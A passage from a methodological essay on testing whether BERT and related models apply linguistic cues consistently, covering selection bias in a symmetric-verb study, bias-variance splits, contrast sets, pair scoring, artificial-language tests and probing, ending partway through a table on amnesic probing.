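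But Tanchip and colleagues don't say which model's predictions had to meet the limit, and there are signs that BERT's did not. Errors spread evenly between zero and one point would give an MSE of 0.33. To reach 0.45, BERT's errors would have to cluster near the limit, which would be strange. They illustrate this part of their analysis with "The woman and the real Saint Nicholas resembled each other", which people rated 1.0 and for which BERT predicted 3.15. If that sentence is in the subset, the limit cannot have applied to BERT.

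If the limit applied only to the feature model, and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same bell-curve calculation would give an expected MSE of 0.30 for the feature model and 0.71 for BERT. That reversal would be larger than the one observed, even if BERT had no trouble with linguistic features. A limit on the hybrid's predictions alone would distort this comparison less, but it would make the hybrid look better than it is.

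Results from other tasks suggest that this is a practical concern. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models to remove the easy examples from four test sets, then tested all the models on the rest. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering. A model dropped several places when the filter used its own pretrained version, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. The symmetry study removed hard sentences instead of easy ones, so its filter should help whichever model it was based on.

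*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that reusing data is circular only when the same result both motivates a claim and counts as further support for it. By that standard, selecting sentences by prediction error is unacceptable, but selecting them by human agreement is fine because the ratings existed before any model made a prediction.

Filtering with one training run and scoring another would not be enough either. *The random analyst* (2026) explains that new data help because the chance fluctuations behind the selection no longer affect the conclusion. A second run would remove the effect of those fluctuations, but if the feature model reliably does badly on certain sentences, removing them still improves its score in every later run. The test has to drop the limit altogether, and doesn't need it anyway, because it should find sentences on which BERT ignores "each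 other" and misses by two points.

### How much five groups can show

Exact matches on all 18 features are rare. The 16 yes-or-no features alone allow 65,536 combinations, though many are impossible in practice. A researcher therefore has to decide which features to hold fixed, and different choices give different groups. Tanchip and colleagues describe their five groups as ones in which the features systematically explain the symmetry. If they chose the groups for that reason, the subset is biased towards the feature model.

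The number of groups also limits the precision of the result. Sentences in one group are similar by design, so the sixteenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide the same information.

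The 76 sentences are split into groups of about 15. With *ρ* = 0.1 they give about as much information as 31 independent sentences, and with *ρ* = 0.5 about as much as nine. The feature model is an extreme case because its error is practically the same for every sentence in a group if those sentences have the same codes and the same human score. The 76 sentences then provide only about five separate results.

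The effect can be large in real tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems and measured how much a language model's score varied from one set to the next. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each set had one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 when it had ten problems from each of ten templates.

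Tanchip and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the subset and no results for the separate groups. BERT's MSE was 0.27 higher than the feature model's. If the five groups were of equal size, a standard 95% interval for this difference would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the five group differences was below about 0.22. Differences of 0.90, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, for example, average 0.27 but have a standard deviation of 0.37. In that case most of BERT's disadvantage would come from one group, perhaps from one feature, and there would be little reason to expect it elsewhere.

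Even a published confidence interval would need to be read with care. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated right-or-wrong answers and found that the usual 95% interval for 100 independent questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The rate was lower for smaller sets, and resampling the questions did not fix this. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable at every size.

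Resampling whole groups tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. On a set of programming tasks, Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true score 91% of the time with eight groups, 82% with four and 53% with two. The symmetry data have five groups, so an interval for them would probably also be too narrow.

The reversal may still be real, but small experiments are a poor basis for estimating the size of an effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, concluded that underpowered experiments are common in natural language processing and make exaggerated findings more likely.

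### Separating inconsistency from a constant error

Even if a larger, unfiltered subset confirmed that BERT had the higher MSE, it would still be unclear whether BERT treats the cues inconsistently. A model that rates every "each other" sentence 0.7 points too high has a high error, but it treats the cue consistently.

The feature model, by contrast, is consistent by design, and would be just as consistent with random weights. A low error within a group therefore means only that its one score for the group was about right. Getting one score right is much easier than what BERT has to do, because BERT's input differs from sentence to sentence.

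To separate the two kinds of error, take a group of *n* sentences that all have the same human score *y*. Let *pᵢ* be the model's prediction for sentence *i* and *p̄* the average of its predictions. Then

MSE = (*p̄* − *y*)² + (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far off the model is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its predictions differ within the group. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) uses the same kind of split to judge estimates of a model's performance on small groups of questions.

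Here is an invented example. Four sentences contain "each other", and people rate all of them 1.0:

| Verb | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| argued with | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| met | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| pushed | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| photographed | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Average prediction | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Squared bias | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| MSE | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two models have the same MSE, but only Model B has a problem with systematic generalisation. It predicts well for verbs that are usually symmetric but fails on "photographed", where the symmetric reading depends entirely on "each other". Subtracting 0.7 from each of Model A's predictions would nearly eliminate its error, while no constant correction would do the same for Model B.

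The published BERT predictions allow this calculation for only two sentences. BERT predicted 3.15 for the sentence about the woman and Saint Nicholas and 1.23 for "USSR and USA argue with each other", while people rated both 1.0. The squared bias is 1.42 and the variance is 0.92, so even in a pair that Tanchip and colleagues chose to illustrate inconsistency, about 60% of the squared error comes from predictions that are too high on average. Two sentences are far too few to estimate either number. Splitting the error this way for all five groups would show whether BERT's 0.45 comes mainly from inconsistency, and the published data and code should make this possible.

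A model that predicts 2.6 for every sentence in the dataset has a variance of zero but has learned no cues, so a low variance alone does not show that a model has learned a cue. The model's average prediction must also change when the cue is absent, by about as much as the human score does.

The split also depends on the human scores within a group being equal. If they differ, a good model's predictions should differ too, and the formula would count this as inconsistency. Matching features don't guarantee equal scores. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that even simple conjunctions are not always reversible. "Night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. A researcher could code both phrases with the same features, and people would still be right to treat them differently.

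### The attention map

Tanchip and colleagues offer further evidence that the problem lies with "each other". They display each model's last-layer attention weights for the same two sentences. BERT gave "each other" little weight in the "resembled" sentence, where its prediction was far too high, and a lot of weight in the "argue" sentence, where its prediction was nearly right. The hybrid gave it a lot of weight in both sentences and predicted 1.05 and 1.01.

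The pattern is suggestive, but the sentences do not isolate this cue well. Both have a conjoined subject and a verb on the study's list of symmetric verbs, so a model could get either sentence right without using "each other". BERT's 3.15 is a bad mistake because it missed three signs of symmetry at once, but for the same reason the mistake cannot be attributed to any one of them. The sentences also differ in length. Attention weights sum to 1, so an average word gets about 10% in a ten-word sentence and 14% in a seven-word one.

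Researchers also disagree about what attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. If a model would give the same answer whether or not it attended to a word, a high weight on that word is not a good explanation of the answer.

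Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this does not rule out attention as an explanation, since that depends on what counts as one. The alternative weights did poorly in one of their tests, which suggests that the weights a model learns do contain useful information. They recommended several checks, including comparing the learned weights with uniform ones and measuring how much they vary between training runs. Tanchip and colleagues report neither. Variation between runs matters more here, because a BERT model from another run might have attended to "each other" in both sentences or in neither.

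Much of this debate concerned older networks with a single attention step. The weights are harder to interpret in BERT, which has at least 12 layers. By the last layer, the vector for "resembled" may already contain information from "each other", so the model could use the phrase while giving it almost no weight there. A high weight shows only that the layer takes in the vector at that position, which by then also contains information from the rest of the sentence.

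Changing the input is a more direct test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a paper on legal cases, defends attention as a partial explanation but checks it by removing the sentences with the highest attention weights and measuring how the predictions change. Removal doesn't work well for "each other", because "The woman and the real Saint Nicholas resembled" is not a complete sentence, so the researcher has to substitute something else.

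A map of this kind could still help suggest hypotheses. If BERT's error were consistently larger in sentences where "each other" has a low weight, across dozens of verbs and several runs, a low weight would at least be useful for predicting a larger error. A single sentence with a low weight and a bad prediction is not enough to establish that.

### A better controlled test

Most of these problems have straightforward solutions, though they require more sentences than the original 400.

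The researcher should fix the groups before training any model. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for data that researchers have already used to choose a question, notes that testing only hypotheses specified in advance avoids this problem entirely. For "each other", one group could contain active, past-tense sentences with two human participants and the reciprocal phrase, and a second could contain sentences with the same features but without the phrase. Both groups should include verbs that are not normally symmetric, such as "push" and "applaud".

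Raters then score the sentences. The main test uses only those that every rater gave the same score, and the rest go into a separate comparison. The researcher does not exclude any sentence because of a model's prediction.

As in the original study, the test verbs should be absent from training, and preferably their close relatives should be too. Each group also needs many verbs. Ten sentences with "push" mostly show how BERT treats "push", whereas one sentence for each of ten verbs shows whether the effect of the cue holds across verbs. Qiu's results on templates suggest that adding verbs would increase precision much more than adding sentences for the same verbs.

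Researchers need to train the model several times because copies with almost the same overall score can behave very differently on specific constructions, as the 100-run study of BERT showed. They should calculate the bias and variance within each run before averaging them across runs. Averaging the predictions first would hide inconsistency within each run, because different runs may fail on different verbs and their errors would partly cancel out.

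Rim and Choi found this effect when they gave the symmetry questionnaire to Google's chatbot Gemini Advanced seven times. The correlation of a single run with the average human ratings was between about 0.70 and 0.84, with a mean of 0.77. Averaging all seven runs raised the correlation to 0.85, but a user only ever gets a single run.

The results need uncertainty intervals that take the groups and verbs into account. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. The researcher should instead compare the effects directly, by subtracting one model's squared error from the other's for each sentence and estimating how much this difference changes between the controlled groups and the rest of the data.

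Some very small groups may still be unavoidable, since some combinations of features are rare. One option is to set a minimum group size and limit how many features define a group, as the statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) allows. Another is to estimate all the groups together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) predicts performance in each group from the group's properties, so each estimate also uses data from groups that share a property. This was considerably more accurate than treating each group separately, especially for small groups. It gave reliable estimates even for some groups with fewer than 25 observations, compared with an average of about 15 in the five symmetry groups.

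The decisive measurement would be BERT's variance in the "each other" group, across verbs it had not trained on. If this were clearly larger than the hybrid's in nearly every run, and the largest errors were on verbs that are not normally symmetric, that would be strong evidence that BERT applies the cue unevenly. If the variance were small and the bias large, BERT would be applying the cue consistently but underestimating its effect, and the feature model's lead on the controlled sentences would have nothing to do with systematic generalisation.

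To credit the linguistic features with any gain in consistency, the researcher would also have to show that BERT does not become more consistent in the control with shuffled feature codes.

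## Whether a model reads the same cue the same way in matched sentences

Sentences with the same coded features can still differ in verbs, names and length, so an error on one could have many causes. Matched sentences differ in one known respect, and the right answer to one determines the right answer to the other. If a model gets only one right, the difference either changed its answer when it should not have, or did not change it when it should have.

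### Scoring pairs and groups

Ordinary accuracy scores each sentence separately. Pair scoring counts a matched pair as correct only if the model gets both sentences right, and group scoring applies the same rule to larger sets of matched sentences.

Pair scores and average accuracy can differ widely. In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger (2020) put 18 nouns into the prompts "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" and compared the probabilities of a true and a false ending. With the first prompt, BERT ranked the true ending higher for every noun ("bird" over "tree"). With the second, it ranked the false ending higher for every noun, so it chose "A robin is not a bird". Its average accuracy was 50%, which looks like guessing, but its pair score was 0% because adding "not" never changed which ending it ranked higher.

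If a model gets a share *p* of the first sentences right and a share *q* of the second, its pair score (the share of pairs with both sentences right) is at least *p* + *q* − 1 and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. If the errors on the two sentences are unrelated, it is *p* × *q*. With 80% on each, the pair score could be anything from 60% to 80%, and unrelated errors would give 64%. With 95% accuracy on each sentence and unrelated errors, a model would get 81% of groups of four completely right but only 60% of groups of ten, so group scores are comparable only for groups of the same size.

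Pair scoring also suits symmetric relations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a model gets credit only if it names both Lisa Simpson as a sibling of Bart and Bart as a sibling of Lisa. BERT scored higher on this test than the much larger GPT-3.

### Contrast sets

Most test sets do not come with matched sentences, but experts can add them. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend making small edits to existing test examples, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, they turned a complaint that a film fails to connect with its audience into praise for how deeply it connects. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right.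 They advise against choosing the edits based on a model's answers, since that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. This avoids a problem with the symmetry study, which selected sentences by prediction error.

They built contrast sets for ten datasets. Three of the results, in per cent:

| Task | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
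| Is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | A parser using ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The film reviews have only two possible labels, and the edit reverses the right one, so a model that gets exactly one version right has given both versions the same label. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited versions. If the 93.8% also held for the 488 reviews that the researchers edited, the lowest possible pair score would be 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, almost exactly what BERT got. On that assumption, nearly all of BERT's failures came from giving both versions the same label, which it did for about 22% of the reviews.

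The parser did even worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Random guessing would get both sentences in such a pair right 25% of the time, but the parser did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it chose mainly by the words "demanded talks with" and almost never changed its choice when the rest of the phrase changed. An ordinary test would probably miss this, because it rarely contains the same three words with two different continuations.

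To check whether the edited examples were harder than the originals, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, leaving out whoever had written the examples. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on questions about which person or thing a passage refers to. These testers knew the tasks unusually well, but their scores make it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the models' failures.

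Contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the rule, because experts can only try a few of the possible edits. They are fairly quick to make, though. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand examples took one person roughly a week of work.

### Robins and cars

Ettinger found that BERT's top five answers included the right category for all 18 nouns, which made BERT look very good at categorising things. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, asked whether BERT could still give the right category when the nouns were plural instead of singular. If BERT can complete "A robin is a ___", it should also be able to complete "Robins are ___".

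They limited the choice to nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. They counted the category word with the highest probability as BERT's answer. In the plural test, the nine category words were plural too. They used Ettinger's 18 nouns and a larger set of 576, all of which have only one sense in the dictionary database WordNet.

For comparison, they used static word embeddings, including word2vec. These models can't complete a sentence, so the researchers took the category whose vector was most similar to the noun's as the answer. The table gives the scores in per cent. The last column is the pair score divided by the singular score, which is the share of correct singular answers that were also correct in the plural.

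| Nouns | Model | Singular | Plural | Both | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | BERT | 100.00 | 77.78 | 77.78 | 78 |
| 18 | word2vec | 83.33 | 100.00 | 83.33 | 100 |
| 576 | BERT | 67.53 | 44.10 | 36.63 | 54 |
| 576 | word2vec | 60.59 | 54.69 | 43.75 | 72 |

On the larger set, BERT got 389 nouns right in the singular, but only 211 of these were also right in the plural. Testing only the singular would have made BERT's consistent knowledge look nearly twice as large as it was. For example, BERT completed "A car is a ___" with "vehicle" but "Cars are ___" with "trees". It also gave "fish" for aircraft and bedbugs.

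Word2vec did worse than BERT in the singular but better on pairs. Similarly, the feature model did worse than BERT on all the symmetry sentences but better on the controlled ones. Word2vec's consistency was not automatic, because it has different vectors for "robin" and "robins".

The small set was misleading mainly because its nouns were easy. BERT's singular score alone fell from 100% to 68% on the larger set. Pair scoring would have given some warning even with the small set's 18 nouns, since BERT got 14 pairs right and word2vec got 15, but a difference of one noun means very little.

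Ravichander and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences from Wikipedia in which a category word could replace the noun, such as "A ___ perches in its nest". BERT got 73.66% of these right. It got all three tests right for only a third of the nouns that had such a sentence.

The researchers suspect that BERT mostly remembers statements from its training text. BERT was right for 78% of the nouns for which Wikipedia contains the exact wording "[noun] is a [category]", about 11 percentage points above its average. This is consistent with their suspicion, but such statements may also be more common for nouns that are easier to categorise.

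### Whether the two prompts ask the same thing

The plural prompt may not be a fair match for the singular one. The next word after "A robin is a" is very likely to be a noun, but an adjective such as "small" is at least as natural as a noun after "Robins are". *Visualizing the Obvious* (2022) used prompts like "motorcycles are ___" to get models to produce properties rather than categories. If BERT gives most of the probability to adjectives, its ranking of nine unlikely nouns may not reflect what it has learned about robins.

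One of Ravichander and colleagues' own controls supports this objection. They removed the connecting words and gave BERT only the noun and a blank:

| BERT's accuracy on 576 nouns | Noun and blank only | Full prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 30.56 | 67.53 | 36.97 |
| Plural | 39.76 | 44.10 | 4.34 |

The singular prompt "A … is a" more than doubled BERT's score, while the plural prompt "are" hardly helped. A pair counts as correct only if both forms are right, so the pair score can't exceed the plural score. The weak plural prompt therefore limited BERT to 44.1% on pairs, barely above word2vec's 43.75%. When BERT was right about a noun in the plural, it was also right in the singular 83% of the time. Most of the loss therefore comes from BERT's general trouble with the plural prompt, which didn't affect word2vec because it used no prompt.

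Wording has large effects even when the number stays the same. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, gave BERT 863 nouns and let it choose any word in its vocabulary:

| Prompt | Right category is BERT's first answer |
|---|---|
| A robin is a type of ___ | 16.2% |
| A robin is a ___ | 30.3% |
| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3% |

The best of these prompts beat the worst by 32 points, more than the 23 points between BERT's singular and plural scores. The two studies used different nouns and scoring, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, BERT's trouble with "Robins are ___" may not come from the change of number. Hanna and Mareček argue that very simple prompts can hide what BERT has learned. They avoided plural prompts because BERT splits many plural category words into several pieces, which can't fill a single blank.

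Ettinger found a similar effect with negation. Hardly anyone would say "A robin is not a tree", although it is true. With more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", the larger BERT gave the true ending a higher probability in all the negative sentences and 75% of the positive ones. With sentences chosen to sound less natural, it again got every negative one wrong. The comparison used only 16 basic sentences, but it shows that BERT does not always ignore negation.

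This objection is only partly convincing. A person who had to choose one of nine categories for "Cars are ___" would surely choose "vehicles", however odd the prompt. BERT also gives different answers to three wordings of the same question, so it isn't treating them uniformly. The results show that its answers depend heavily on the prompt. But because the plural prompt is a poor one, they don't show that BERT lacks knowledge about cars when the word is plural.

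### An artificial language with invented words

Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell avoided the problems of natural wording by building an artificial language. Each sentence has a quantifier, a noun and a verb, and can also have an adjective, a phrase after the noun, and a negation, as in "All brown dogs that bark don't run". The model has to classify the logical relation between two sentences as one of seven types, and a program can work out the right one exactly.

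The nouns and verbs came in sets of six each, arranged from specific to general, such as "dogs", "mammals" and "animals". Function words such as "all", "some" and "don't" appeared with every set and always meant the same thing. In the larger of two training conditions, the models trained on 185 sets and nearly 480,000 sentence pairs. This gave them a lot of varied evidence about what the function words mean.

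Goodwin and colleagues then replaced the nouns and verbs with 20 sets of invented ones. A person can tell that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" contradict each other without knowing what a blicket is. The researchers used three tests:

- **Changing a function word.** They took a pair that the model had classified correctly, such as "All blickets wug" and "All blockets wug", and changed the first "all" to "some". They used only changes that alter the right answer, so a model could not pass by ignoring the change.
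- **Identical content words.** Both sentences had the same noun and verb, so the function words alone determined the answer.
- **Reversed order.** They took a correctly classified pair and swapped its two sentences. If the first sentence implied the second, the second now implies the first. If the two contradicted each other, they still do.

The first and third tests start from correct answers, so their scores are the same kind of measure as the share of BERT's singular answers that survived.

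On new combinations of familiar words, accuracy was about 95%. Negation pairs, in which exactly one of the two sentences must be true, were much harder with invented words. The table shows the average accuracy and the standard deviation across word sets, in percentage points, after the larger amount of training:

| Encoder | Familiar words, all relations | Negation, identical content words | Negation, reversed order |
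|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (GRU) | 95.1 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 12.3 | 70.5 ± 33.7 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 96.2 ± 0.7 | 85.5 ± 14.1 | 65.6 ± 35.1 |
| Recurrent with attention | 94.9 ± 1.1 | 80.0 ± 16.6 | 84.3 ± 23.9 |
| Convolutional | 95.2 ± 0.6 | 73.7 ± 18.3 | 77.8 ± 26.0 |

The standard deviations are the most telling result because the 20 invented sets have the same structure and differ only in their arbitrary words. A model that treats "all" and "don't" uniformly should do about equally well on each set. The LSTM averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so it got most reversed pairs right with some sets of words and very few with others, even though it had classified every one of those pairs correctly in the original order.

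The first test also gave uneven results. One change deleted the phrase after the noun from one sentence of a negation pair. After the smaller amount of training, the encoder with attention got every case right when the deletion was in the first sentence, but only 87% when it was in the second.

When the number of training sets increased from 20 to 185, the accuracy of the encoder with attention on negation pairs with identical content words rose from 24% to 80%, while the LSTM's fell from 91% to 86%. Goodwin and colleagues balanced the content words but not the seven relations, so the models may have seen relatively few negation pairs. That could explain a low average, but not why accuracy depends on which invented words a pair contains.

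These models were recurrent and convolutional encoders, not BERT. They had no pretraining on ordinary text, and they turned each sentence into a separate vector before comparing the two. BERT can process both sentences together, so its attention can link "all" in one to "some" in the other. The experiment shows that a model can be highly accurate on held-out sentences and still treat function words unevenly, even in a language without exceptions, but it doesn't show how BERT would perform.

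*SETI* (Fu and Frank, 2023) provides some evidence from pretrained models tested on English sentences. "Someone realizes that a boy is jumping into the water" implies that a kid is jumping into the water, but the same sentence with "hopes" does not. To get this right, a model has to combine the effect of the verb with the fact that a boy is a kid. Six pretrained models did well on new combinations when their training had shown how to combine these two steps. When it had not, their scores were 40 to 100 points lower. Adding a few examples of how to combine the steps greatly improved their scores, so the models could learn to do this but often did not without such examples.

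Small changes also cause errors in a model trained specifically to be systematic. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that their transformer, which translates invented words into coloured discs, got every test string right in its best run, while 25 people averaged 80.7%. In their reply of June 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed one colour word in a string that the model had solved. The model got the new string right in only 46% of the possible pairings of words with colours, or 64% when they shuffled the examples from which it had to work out the language. Accuracy also depended on which colour the model had to use in a new way, and was 62% for green and 16% for yellow with the examples in their original order. Lake and Baroni had acknowledged that their method does not automatically extend to forms the model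 has not practised, but the new string had the same form as the one the model had solved.

### Consistently wrong answers

A model can have a high surviving share without having learned anything, just as it can have a low variance in the symmetry ratings. In the test with 576 nouns, a model that always gave the most common category would score 22.92% in the singular, in the plural and on pairs, so all its correct answers would survive the change of number. The surviving share therefore means little without the pair score.

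The pair score has the opposite weakness, because it counts all failures alike. BERT got 25% of the nouns wrong in both forms. If it answered "tool" both times for a vehicle, it had the fact wrong but handled singular and plural consistently. If it answered "tool" and then "fish", it was inconsistent as well. Researchers could separate these cases by also counting how often the two answers agree, right or wrong.

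The test needs pairs where the change should not affect the answer, as from "robin" to "robins", and pairs where it should reverse the answer, as with "not". A model can be consistent on the first kind by ignoring the sentence altogether, but a model that ignores the change gets none of the second kind right. A model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes would do well on the second kind and badly on the first.

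### Controls for a uniform reading

Here is how a group of matched sentences could test "each other":

| First sentence | Second sentence | Does the second follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse and the pilot photographed each other. | The pilot photographed the nurse. | Yes |
| The nurse and the pilot photographed each other. | The nurse photographed the pilot. | Yes |
| The nurse and the pilot photographed the bridge. | The pilot photographed the nurse. | No |
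| The nurse photographed the pilot. | The pilot photographed the nurse. | No |

A model that relied on word overlap would answer "yes" four times, and one that treated photographing as always one-sided would answer "no" four times. Both would have 50% average accuracy and a group score of zero.

The researcher would repeat the group with the same range of verbs as in the controlled test of ratings, and with invented verbs such as "blicked". With an invented verb, the model can't rely on typical uses it has learned, so only "each other" can justify the two "yes" answers.

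Several controls would deal with the objections to the robin test. One is to fix several wordings in advance, including "one another" for "each other", and report the results for each. If the model fails with only one wording, that wording is probably the problem. Another is to replace "the nurse" with "the chef", which should not change the model's answers. How often they change anyway gives a baseline for instability unrelated to the cue.

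For the category test, both prompts should have a blank that takes a noun, as in "a ___, such as a robin" and "___, such as robins". The researcher could also subtract each category word's probability after a neutral subject such as "things". This would show whether BERT predicted "trees" because the subject was "cars" or because it tends to predict "trees" in that position.

People should do the same task as the model, in the same format. Cao and colleagues criticise earlier studies of word relations for not measuring human performance, since without it nobody knows what score is achievable.

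There would be good evidence that the model reads "each other" unevenly if people got nearly all the groups right while the model, across several wordings and training runs, did well with "photographed" but badly with "pushed" or "blicked". If it failed the same row of the table with every verb, it would be reading the phrase uniformly but wrongly. Only a high group score across verbs, including invented ones, would support the conclusion that it reads the phrase uniformly and correctly.

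## Whether a failing model lacks a linguistic feature or does not use it

If a model interprets "photographed each other" correctly but "pushed each other" wrongly, its vectors may contain no usable information that the pushing was mutual. Or they may contain it, while the output layer relies on something else, such as the fact that pushing usually goes one way. A few well-chosen examples might fix the second problem by teaching the model to use the information, but they would probably not fix the first.

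Research on this question tests three different claims:

- The feature can be read from the model's vectors.
- The model uses the feature, so changing it inside the model changes the answers.
- The model prefers the feature to a shortcut when both fit the training examples.

### What a probe can and cannot show

To probe BERT for grammatical number, a researcher runs it on many sentences, saves the vector *r* of each noun at one layer, and labels each noun as singular or plural. BERT's own parameters stay fixed. A linear probe then learns one weight for each of the 768 numbers in the vector, plus a constant:

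probability of singular = σ(θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + … + θ₇₆₈r₇₆₈ + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe labels new nouns correctly, the number of a noun can be read from its vector.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, probed every layer of the smaller BERT for number. The probe could read number almost perfectly from visible nouns and verbs, as expected, since a word like "keys" is plural in any sentence. They also replaced the verb with a blank marker, whose starting vector contains no information about number. By the middle layers, the probe could recover almost all of that information from the marker's position. BERT had therefore brought information about the subject's number to the verb's position.

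This doesn't show that BERT uses the information to choose a verb. The probe learns from labels that BERT never received, and it may pick up a pattern that BERT's later layers ignore. A powerful probe can also learn to compute the feature itself, because the vectors contain roughly as much information as the sentence does. Even a score above chance can mislead, because probes have beaten chance on labels with no linguistic meaning in earlier work cited in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020).

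A low score isn't conclusive either, since a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

The choice of feature also matters. A probe for whether a sentence contains "each other" would almost certainly succeed, because the starting vectors of those two words already identify them. A more useful probe would detect that the pilot photographed the nurse, even when the verb was not in the probe's training data.

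### Whether readable features go with right answers

If BERT uses the features that probes find, it should do better on sentences whose features probes can predict more accurately. In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) tested this with 68 features, including sentence length, the share of words that are nouns, and the depth of the syntactic tree. For each feature, they trained a linear probe to predict its value from BERT's vector for the whole sentence. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the true values, compared with 0.38 for predictions from sentence length alone.

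They then fine-tuned BERT on ten tasks. In each, it had to identify whether the writer of an English text was a native speaker of Italian or of one other language. Accuracy ranged from 70% for Spanish to 86% for Korean. Fine-tuning BERT made most features harder to recover from its representations, especially in the upper layers and on the tasks with languages close to Italian.

Finally, Miaschi and colleagues compared the sentences that BERT classified correctly with those it misclassified. The probes' errors differed significantly between the two groups for well over half of the features, and the probes predicted most of these features more accurately for the correctly classified sentences. This was true even when the vectors came from BERT before fine-tuning. Miaschi and colleagues concluded that BERT's linguistic knowledge helps it to classify correctly.

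The evidence for this is weak, because the correctly classified sentences were also longer, by three to nine words on average. Many of the features are proportions, which vary more in short sentences. One extra noun changes the share of nouns by 20 percentage points in a five-word sentence and by five in a twenty-word one. A probe would therefore tend to make larger errors on short sentences, which also contain fewer clues to the writer's native language. The researchers found that length alone predicted the features slightly less well in the correctly classified group, but this doesn't rule out the problem with proportions.

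*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including BERT's close relatives RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa but not BERT itself. The researchers used three kinds of probe to try to recover the syntactic links between words, such as the link from a verb to its subject. They compared the probes' accuracy with the models' results on BLiMP, which has 67 suites of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

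Probe accuracy hardly predicted the results. The best of the three probes explained about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. Among individual phenomena, the only significant relationship was for words like "himself" that must match an earlier noun. This may be a coincidence, because a control probe unrelated to syntax significantly predicted the results on irregular verb forms.

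With only 32 models, a correlation below about 0.35 would not reach significance, so a modest relationship could exist. But the finer comparisons were also negative. In four difficult suites, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as that between subject and verb. In three of these suites, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of the sentences for most models, about as often as two coin flips would match. Only 8 of the 67 suites had at least five models with significantly better probe scores on the pairs they got right.

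A probe is therefore a poor way to predict whether a model will get a sentence right. It is still a useful first step, because asking whether a model uses a feature has little point if no probe can detect that feature.

### Removing a feature

A stronger test is to intervene, which means changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its answers. Elazar and colleagues removed features from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear probe, then subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the direction θ the probe had found:

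new *r* = *r* − (θ·*r* / θ·θ) θ.

They trained another probe on the new vectors, removed its direction too, and continued until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides amnesic probing into four steps. The researcher checks that the vectors contain the feature, that removing it makes the model's predictions worse, that removing the same amount of random information does less damage, and that giving the feature back restores the original performance.

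The table shows BERT's results, in percentages, on its main pretraining task, predicting hidden words. Before any removal, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of the words correctly.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing the feature | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
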